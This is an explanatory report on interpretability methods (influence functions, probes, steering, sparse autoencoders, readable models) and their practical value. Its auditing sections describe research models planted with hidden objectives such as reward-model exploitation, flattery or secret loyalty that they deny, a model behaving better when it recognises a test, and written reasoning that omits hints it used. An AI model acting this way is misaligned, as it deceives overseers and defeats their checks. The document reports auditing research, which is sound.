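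Data scientists may also misread the tools they use every day. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they looked for common machine learning problems using two tools, the SHAP software and an interpretable model that draws a separate curve for each feature. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Inaccurate explanations can't be the whole reason for these mistakes, because the interpretable model displays its actual calculation.

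### Tracing a fault to the training data

A heatmap marks part of an input, and the developer still has to work out what in the training data made that part matter. An influence function starts from the training data instead. It estimates how a prediction would change if one example had been absent from training, without the cost of retraining:

influence of z = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

estimated change in f after removing z = −(influence of z) ÷ n

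Here z is one of n training examples, f is the prediction or other quantity of interest, and ℓ(z) is the model's error on z. The slope ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far that pull would move them. The slope ∇f converts that movement into a change in f.

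The simplest model the lender could use predicts the same risk of default, θ, for everyone in a group. Let y be 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and let the error be (y − θ)² ÷ 2. Training then sets θ to the group's default rate, which is 0.20 if 4 of 20 people defaulted. Both ∇f and H equal 1, and ∇ℓ for one defaulter is θ − y = −0.8, so her influence is 0.8. Removing her should lower the prediction by 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.04, to 0.16. Retraining without her gives 3 ÷ 19, or about 0.158.

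If she had repaid and the lender had recorded her wrongly, the lender should relabel her instead. Relabeling is equivalent to removing a defaulter (−0.04) and adding someone who repaid (−0.01), so the new prediction is 0.15. Retraining also gives 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

In a deep network, H is very large and training may not end at the minimum the formula assumes, so the software has to approximate, which makes the estimates rougher. They can still be good enough to rank examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 work by Koh and Liang, who used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and make a model more accurate. Heatmaps did poorly at finding mislabelled examples in the 2020 debugging tests.

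Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used the method in *CUPID* to choose training data for robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. They ran each trained robot up to 100 times in simulation, or 25 times in the real world, and scored every success as 1 and every failure as −1. They used the expected score as f to estimate how much each demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance, then removed the worst demonstrations and retrained the robot.

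One of their tasks, in which a robot pulled a book from a shelf, contained a shortcut. The robot had to pull the book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. Most demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 trials, and in 21 of 25 after the researchers filtered the demonstrations by influence. A rival method that compared failed and successful runs appears to have picked out the stacked book instead of the background.

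Orgad and colleagues say this work achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data. That figure comes from one simulated task for two robot arms, in which a model trained on fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations succeeded more often than the published model. The new model also had a tenth as many parameters, so the data weren't the only difference. On an easier task, about 15% of the demonstrations was enough. On another task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

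The best selection for the two-armed task also relied on a separate measure of demonstration quality for half its weighting, but the same mixture barely improved results on the bookshelf task. A developer can therefore use influence scores to decide which examples to remove first, but she has to retrain the model to learn how many to remove, or whether to remove any.

In these experiments, software did the ranking and removing, so nobody had to interpret the scores. That may be partly why the experiments succeeded. When people in the 2022 study judged models themselves by looking at influential training images, they rated sound and faulty models the same.

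### When to test the model directly

Orgad and colleagues argue that standard evaluations can detect failures but can't explain where they come from. The marker swap is a counterexample, because it identified a cause without explaining anything else about the network. But someone had to suspect the markers first, and the heatmaps prompted that suspicion. It is hard to judge how often explanations reveal something that direct tests would miss. Orgad and colleagues themselves complain that many interpretability studies lack rigorous comparisons with other approaches.

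Comparing error rates across subgroups is usually the easiest way to start looking for faults. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a tube called a chest drain, and a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested this on two public X-ray collections and found that models performed worse when the researchers left out images with drains.

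A model's overall detection rate can hide such a problem. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have drains, and that a model detects 95% of those cases but only 50% of the others. It detects 86% overall but misses half of the patients who still need a diagnosis. The difference between the two groups doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on drains, because collapsed lungs without drains may be smaller and harder to see.

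Altering the input can settle that question. If a developer digitally removes the drain and the model changes its answer, but removing same-sized patches elsewhere doesn't change it, the drain is responsible. If she already suspects a particular feature, she should run this test before drawing any heatmaps. Researchers in the 2022 study used the same method to confirm which of their models were faulty.

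Counterfactual images can help when she doesn't suspect a particular cause, or when the difference isn't in one particular place. DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to turn negative X-rays into images that looked like positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed how opaque the lungs looked, as the disease does, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably reversed their predictions on the altered images. Because each image differed in several ways, the researchers still needed the marker swap to isolate one cause. Each of these networks took about a week to train.

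A developer can look for shortcuts in a dataset before she has a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. Tests on four COVID-19 datasets found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx but none in the other three, which medical professionals had assembled. Heatmaps would probably have missed both shortcuts, as they missed the blur.

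| Method | Try it first when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by subgroup | The records already identify the groups, such as hospital or branch | A gap can have several causes |
| Altered inputs | The developer suspects a feature and can change it alone | She needs a suspect |
| Heatmaps | Performance has dropped on new images and nobody knows why | False alarms, and faults with no distinct location |
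| Counterfactual images | The difference may be in contrast, position or overall appearance | Each image changes several things |
| Influence functions | The likely repair is to drop, relabel or collect examples | Rough estimates, at a cost close to that of training |

For a model that uses a table of features, like the lender's, the developer should test altered inputs even earlier. Changing one column and rerunning the model takes minutes, so she can check every feature without waiting for a chart that looks suspicious. However she finds a shortcut, she can keep the altered cases and run them on every later version of the model to check whether retraining has brought the fault back.

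## Acting on explanations of a language model's internals

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions. A developer could check the scoring model by changing one column at a time, but customers can type anything into a chatbot, and a fault may appear only with requests that nobody thought to test. She can also examine what the language model computes as it produces an answer. Her findings could help her decide whether to block a particular request, how to change the chatbot's behaviour, and whether to release it.

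### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. Researchers treat this list as a point in space, and many expect a concept to correspond to a direction in that space.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one concept in the activations. The simplest way to build one is to average the activations for examples with the concept, do the same for examples without it, and subtract:

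w = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

score = h · w

Here h is the list of activations for a new piece of text, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the lists have only two entries. Requests for help with forging payslips average (4, 1) and ordinary requests average (1, 2), so w is (3, −1). The two averages score 11 and 1, and the lender could flag anything above the midpoint of 6. A new request with activations (3, 1) scores 8, so the software would flag it. Other probes find w by training on the labelled examples but use it the same way.

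Steering changes a model's activations while it runs by adding a multiple of a direction w to the activations h, giving h + αw. The remaining layers then continue from the altered activations. If w really represents fraud, a positive α should make the chatbot behave as if the conversation were about fraud. A larger α has a stronger effect but also damages the rest of the answer more.

Both methods require someone to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find concepts without labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that translates the activations x into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

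z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the W and b parameters to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that aren't zero)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable concept. Another language model usually reads the passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". An auditor could read the labels of active features and notice a concept she would not have thought to probe for.

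A feature can also steer the model. The software fixes its value at α and leaves everything else alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give this procedure in three steps, which reduce to one:

x′ = x + (α − z_f) × d_f

Here z_f is the feature's current value and d_f is its row in W_dec. This is the same operation as ordinary steering, except that the direction comes from the autoencoder instead of from labelled examples. Whether SAEs are worth the considerable resources needed to train them therefore depends partly on whether they supply better directions.

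### Judging interpretability by the actions it enables

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, should judge their work by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action, in their sense, is a decision that people wouldn't have made without the insight. Finding a fraud feature in the chatbot therefore qualifies only if someone makes a different decision because of it.

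One framework rates interpretability research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps. Early research that described certain layers as a kind of lookup memory recommended no action, so it rates low on both. Later researchers used that idea to edit facts stored in a model and tested the results, so their work rates high on both.

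Researchers following the checklist first name the problem they hope to solve, the people who would act and the action those people would take. The researchers then carry out the action themselves in a realistic setting. To count as a success, the method should beat standard tools such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). It should also work on other models, leave unrelated abilities intact and make sense to its intended users.

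The interpretability researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues don't disagree. They want the field to keep track of actions, but accept that some work won't lead to any for a long time. The lookup-memory research supports Bau's view, since later editing methods needed it, but a reviewer who demanded an action at the time would have rejected it. Orgad and colleagues' position allows for such work, but gives a funder little help in choosing between two exploratory projects. Their standard is most useful for papers that claim a practical benefit, because reviewers can ask for a comparison with a simpler tool.

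The definition also needs the validation scale because an explanation can guide a bad action, such as when a heatmap leads a tester to reject a sound model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework avoids this problem by counting only the improvement in the decision.

### Changing a model's behaviour

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the kind of comparison that Orgad and colleagues ask for. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

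overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. So if a method forces the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence and the answer becomes gibberish, the answer scores zero overall.

The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

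| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
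| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting the model to include the concept steered it better than every internal method did. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and SAEs scored less than 0.2. The best internal method was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed and which trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer with it.

A direction that detects a concept well may be almost useless for producing it. The trained probe was one of the worst at steering, despite being among the best detectors. So if someone uses a probe to find a "fraud direction", subtracting that direction may not stop the chatbot from helping with fraud.

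The detection results make most of the methods look better than they are, because simply counting words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the passages, and such text probably contains telltale words. The steering task was also narrow. It involved adding a topic to an answer, which these models had learned to do when asked, whereas a developer may need to prevent behaviour that a user is deliberately trying to produce. Wu and colleagues note that users can sometimes get around prompting and fine-tuning, which is one reason researchers became interested in steering.

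SAEs did poorly partly because their labels were poor. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen extended this approach to posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag each post with its topics. They looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag, dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though prompting still did better.

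This narrows the earlier finding, but less than the comparison with LoRA suggests. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on theirs. Their concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept only topics for which the autoencoder had a good feature, but a developer may need to change a behaviour for which it has none. They say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing AxBench's strengths separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the improvement.

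Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAEs for products. They call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking labels. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model talk about baseball, the label correctly describes the feature's effect on the output, which comparing the label with passages that activate the feature can't show. A developer who wants to change the chatbot's behaviour should therefore try a prompt first, then fine-tuning, and consider steering if neither works.

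SAEs have occasionally outperformed the alternatives in such comparisons. In one case, where labelled data were scarce, they were better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns) in its code. Regular expressions are a simple concept with a clear boundary, unlike "unfair treatment of a customer".

### Flagging harmful requests

Probes have done much better at detection. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they had trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They used 4,046 training examples, some of which disguised a harmful request or made a harmless one look harmful. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with kinds of disguise that hadn't appeared in training.

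SAE probes did worse on the new requests than an ordinary linear probe, although the researchers had expected SAEs to do well. They reasoned that a probe using a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples than one using every activation. But the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new requests. Single SAE features couldn't even separate the training examples properly. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

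The SAEs failed to capture some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC on the new requests fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the further-trained SAEs. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few basic concepts. The team couldn't tell which reason mattered more, but it moved most of its effort away from basic research on SAEs.

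A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million requests to the lender's chatbot are fraud attempts, and a probe flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. For every million requests, it catches 99 fraud attempts but also flags 9,999 ordinary requests, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. Blocking every flagged customer would be a poor decision. The probe is better used as a first filter that takes little compute, with a slower model or a person examining the requests it flags.

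Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the result holds more widely. For each of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, they tried several kinds of probe and kept whichever did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. They then added SAE probes to the options. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new examples fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it selected SAE probes more often, but they still brought no average improvement. In a direct comparison on data with some wrong labels, the SAE probe also did not outperform an ordinary one.

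This design guards well against a common mistake, which is to try many SAEs and report the one with the best test score. Some will look better than the alternative by luck. The post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers repeatedly found promising results for SAEs, but the advantage disappeared when they looked for a stronger method to compare with.

SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. While preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues saw that one of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The team removed this and other differences in format before training its probes. The SAEs therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent result, though Kantamneni and colleagues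 found similar faults with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

Researchers usually can't check an SAE's features against the right answer, because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data made from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, so the figure doesn't apply directly to language models, but it is a reason not to treat the absence of a "deception" feature in an SAE as evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

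### Finding a planted fault

Deciding whether to release a model is harder than flagging a request, because the auditor may not know what to look for. Researchers measure how well auditors do by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked four teams of researchers to find a language model's hidden aim. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, and it hid this aim when asked about it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the aim.

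The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference. The successful teams could use SAEs, search the training data and question the model, while the fourth team had neither the internals nor the data. Only one team had less access, so its failure could also have been bad luck. An experiment that gave some teams the data without the internals would better help a regulator decide what access to demand.

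Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has since automated part of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can converse with a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, and that succeeded at the same challenge. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool and found signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. In the chest X-ray example, the heatmaps similarly raised a suspicion that the marker swap then tested. Anthropic has used these agents to help audit its Claude 4 models.

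In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools, so the researchers could compare how much each tool helped.

According to Anthropic's summary, which covers 13 sets of tools, the best ones overall used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, without examining its internals. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but mainly with models whose behaviour was easier to find. Models were also easier to audit when researchers had planted the behaviour by training them on artificial documents rather than demonstrations. A tool's success on one kind of planted fault may therefore be weak evidence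 that it would find a fault that arose by accident.

The summary also describes a "tool-to-agent gap". Some tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers tested them separately, yet the agent did no better with them. It might use a tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to work out what the evidence meant. The gap illustrates the difference between the information in an explanation and its behavioural value, in this case for a machine. AuditBench doesn't test people, who might handle the same evidence better or worse.

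A developer who has both the original model and a fine-tuned version can narrow the search by comparing them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two methods and tests both on AuditBench's models. One isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the parameters, and the other magnifies differences in the words the two models are likely to produce. Neither method would reveal a fault that the original model already had, and an outside auditor might not have the original.

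Guo and colleagues measured a similar gap in their simulated audit. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments without them. They then gave a judge a comment and the one to five most important SAE features, and had it classify whether the audited model's training data had included toxic comments. The judge was Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of a person.

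| SAE features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

For an ideal reasoner, the top three features alone held about 96% of the useful information, and further features added almost nothing. Qwen's accuracy kept rising with the fourth and fifth features, so the model must have left some of the evidence in the first three unused. Perhaps the later features contained the same information in a more recognisable form. Guo and colleagues suggest that training the reader might help more than improving the explanation. Their experiment can't show whether this is true of human auditors, since none took part.

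An auditor would judge a model from many comments, so a gain of 0.04 on each comment can make her much more accurate about the model. Suppose her judgement from a single comment is right 52% of the time without the features and 56% with them. If she looks at 101 comments and goes with the majority of her judgements, she will be right about the model 66% of the time without the features and 89% with them, assuming her mistakes on different comments are independent. If one misleading feature label caused most of her mistakes, looking at more comments would help much less.

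### Internal evidence in a release decision

Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company analysed the model's activations, as one example of concrete and validated work. According to the company's report on the audit, known as a system card, the model often wrote during ordinary tests that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour there might not continue in normal use.

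Behavioural tests alone can't easily show whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, because it might recognise any new test too. Anthropic's researchers found internal directions associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. In some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often, which was evidence that its ordinary scores were somewhat too favourable. But suppressing directions can damage a model's behaviour in general, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated directions.

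Anthropic released the model. The internal evidence changed how a reader should interpret the safety scores and gave the company a reason to build more realistic tests. Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action requires a decision that Anthropic would have made differently without this evidence, which is harder to identify. Evidence that a model is safe must meet an even higher standard. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that using interpretability to verify the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely an unsolved problem, even when the auditor has the model's parameters.

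### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it without special tools. Unlike a rationale written afterwards, this reasoning is available to the model as it produces its answer, so it can be part of how the model reached that answer. But the model can also be influenced by things it never writes down.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

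These rates make written reasoning a good basis for stopping an action but a poor one for approving it. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers depend on an improper hint, and that its reasoning mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases and in no others. An overseer who reads the reasoning can correctly reject five answers. The other 95 look clean, but 15 of them also depend on the hint, so clean reasoning lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 16%.

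The experiment may understate how useful the reasoning is on harder work. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long plan to carry it out. These low rates are also compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding that rationales help predict a model's other answers, since an incomplete account can still be informative.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with contributors from several leading AI developers, recommends monitoring models' written reasoning but warns that its usefulness may be fragile, because changes in training could unintentionally make the reasoning less informative. The hint experiment used models from early 2025, and a developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning would need to repeat such a test with each new model.

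## When an interpretable model or no explanation serves better

The lender's original rule needed no post hoc explanation, because anyone could redo the sum. The need arose only when the lender switched to a neural network. Before it tries to explain the network, it should find out how much accuracy it would lose by going back to a model that people can read. Its loan officers may also make better decisions with something other than an explanation, such as a reliable estimate of how likely the model is to be right.

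### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Her main reason is that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because one that matched it in every case could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in only 90% of cases, readers can't rely on it in any case unless they can tell which 10% are wrong.

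This objection is strong against explanations that consist of a second, simpler model, but weaker against a counterfactual. If the lender reruns its network with a lower debt and the network approves the applicant, it is exactly true that the lower debt would have led to approval. Rudin's other complaint, that explanations leave out too much, still applies, because the counterfactual describes almost nothing else about the network.

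One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may not use race at all. Outsiders can't read the formula to find out, because it is a trade secret.

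People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If a loan officer hears that an applicant is about to lose his job, she knows to allow for that risk herself, because the lender's original rule has no input for job security. With a network that uses a hundred inputs, she can't tell whether the prediction already reflects the risk.

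Rudin adds that complicated models lead to more data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs. Many of those errors won't change the decision, though, and the argument is a reason to use models with few inputs, whether or not they are interpretable.

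### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin believes that accurate simple models are common but hard to find. One program that looks for them, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Rudin reports that these rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives.

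She expects such results elsewhere because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that a large, varied set probably includes at least one that people can read. Suppose the lender tests the network and a short rule on 1,000 past loans, and the network gets 85% right while the rule gets 84%. If they disagree about 100 of the loans, the network was right on 55 of those and the rule on 45, a difference that could easily be luck.

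This argument gives a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. It is most convincing when the outcome is hard to predict, as with repayment or rearrest, because no model can then be much more accurate than the rest. When the input almost settles the answer, as in a clear photograph of a bird, the best models can be right nearly every time, and a crude rule will be much less accurate. Two equally accurate models can also lead a lender to refuse different applicants, so the lender's choice between them decides who gets some of the loans.

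The evidence on structured data mostly supports Rudin, although much of it comes from her own projects. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and a team that included her won a prize with one. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions by more than that.

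An interpretable model can also perform worse than a black box. In data from a durable-goods retailer's price promotion, the best comprehensible rule for choosing which customers to target earned 23 cents (7.5%) less profit per customer than the best black box. A retailer can weigh that loss against the cost of explaining and auditing the black box.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a network for recognising birds that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but not why it gives two throats a high similarity score, because a deep network still calculates the similarity.

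No short rule can handle open-ended language tasks such as answering a customer's question or drafting a letter, but narrower language tasks may not need a large model. In the AxBench tests, counting words detected concepts nearly as well as reading a language model's activations, though the test text was probably too easy. A lender that wants to sort complaints by topic should therefore try word counts first.

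Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule can be computationally very hard, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data. Someone who knows the subject has to define meaningful features, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before using software to help.

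The largest obstacle to using interpretable models may be commercial, since a company can't easily charge for each prediction if its customers can copy the rule onto a card. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This would be easier to enforce than a ban, and it would produce evidence on the accuracy gap in each new use. But a firm that wants to keep its black box would have little reason to build a good interpretable model, so others should be free to build one.

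### What people do with a readable model

People can read a model and still make poor decisions with it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts that a readable model counts as decision support, because the reader still has to work out the options and the trade-offs between them.

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues bear this out. People who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes, unless a note warned them about unusual apartments. The harm also disappeared in an experiment with 1,000 people who estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the model's figure:

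weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice was about the same for people who saw a two-feature formula and people who saw only the output of an eight-feature model. Those who saw a formula corrected the model's large mistakes as well as everyone else did.

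Anchoring, which means staying too close to a number already in view, may have added to the distraction the formula caused. In the earlier experiments, people had just guessed what the model would predict, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who could see the formula guessed well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, the guess in front of them was also too high. Anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the harm, because the formula also did harm in the experiment with the warning notes, where nobody had to guess the model's output.

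The formula was very useful to the researchers themselves when they designed the test cases. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they could see that it would price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. A lender could likewise give the full rule to its developers and auditors, and show it to loan officers only when they ask. The researchers suggest showing the formula only on request, but they didn't test this.

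In a field experiment at a fashion company, seeing how an algorithm worked led people to reject its advice too often. Employees decided how many products to send to each store (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*). Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that half of the decisions came with recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half with recommendations from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of data, along with promotions and holidays.

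Employees overruled the readable algorithm, a simple average, more often. Where the two algorithms performed similarly, the extra overrides led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue. In interviews, employees described inventing stories about why the simple average had gone wrong. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

But the algorithms differed in more than readability. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, and the researchers think this made its advice more acceptable. An employee might also have had a good reason to overrule a three-week average just before a holiday. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from readability.

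A laboratory study avoided this problem by using one algorithm throughout. In Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, 609 people managed an imaginary bread shop, most of them with an algorithm's advice on how many loaves to order. They received different information about it:

| Information about the algorithm | Share of recommendations followed |
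|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| The reasoning behind its design | 46.5% |
| How it calculates an order, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both of these | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside the participant's own | 48.2% |

The fullest explanation significantly reduced how often people followed the algorithm's advice. The step-by-step account alone may have done so too, but that difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the algorithm, so overruling it was usually a mistake. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people believe they could do it better themselves.

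Showing people the algorithm's profits didn't significantly change how often they followed it, but it raised their trust. The researchers recruited the group that saw the profits four months after the others, so this comparison is less reliable. Still, a track record is easy to provide, and unlike the step-by-step account, it addresses whether the advice makes money, which is what a manager most needs to know.

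Seeing a model's workings therefore made people accept too many of its mistakes in one setting and reject too much good advice in the others. A lender can't predict which will happen just from knowing that its rule is easy to read, so it would have to test the display on its own loan officers.

### When the explainer gains from the decision

The lender and the refused applicant want different things, and the lender chooses which explanation to give when several can be true. For the original rule, comparing the applicant with everyone who applied ranked her short credit history as the main reason, while comparing her with people at the cut-off ranked her debt first. If the lender also sells debt consolidation loans, it has a reason to send her the explanation that ranks debt first. If the model uses a postcode that is closely linked to ethnicity, the lender could choose a method that splits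 the postcode's share among correlated features, so that the postcode is no longer listed as a main reason.

The applicant sees only one explanation and can't run the model, so she can't detect either choice. Demanding a more accurate method won't fully protect her, because the right attribution depends on a comparison group that somebody has to choose. The conflict of interest makes this freedom dangerous. A developer explaining a model to a colleague has no reason to pick a misleading comparison, so a method can be useful for debugging but poor for settling a dispute.

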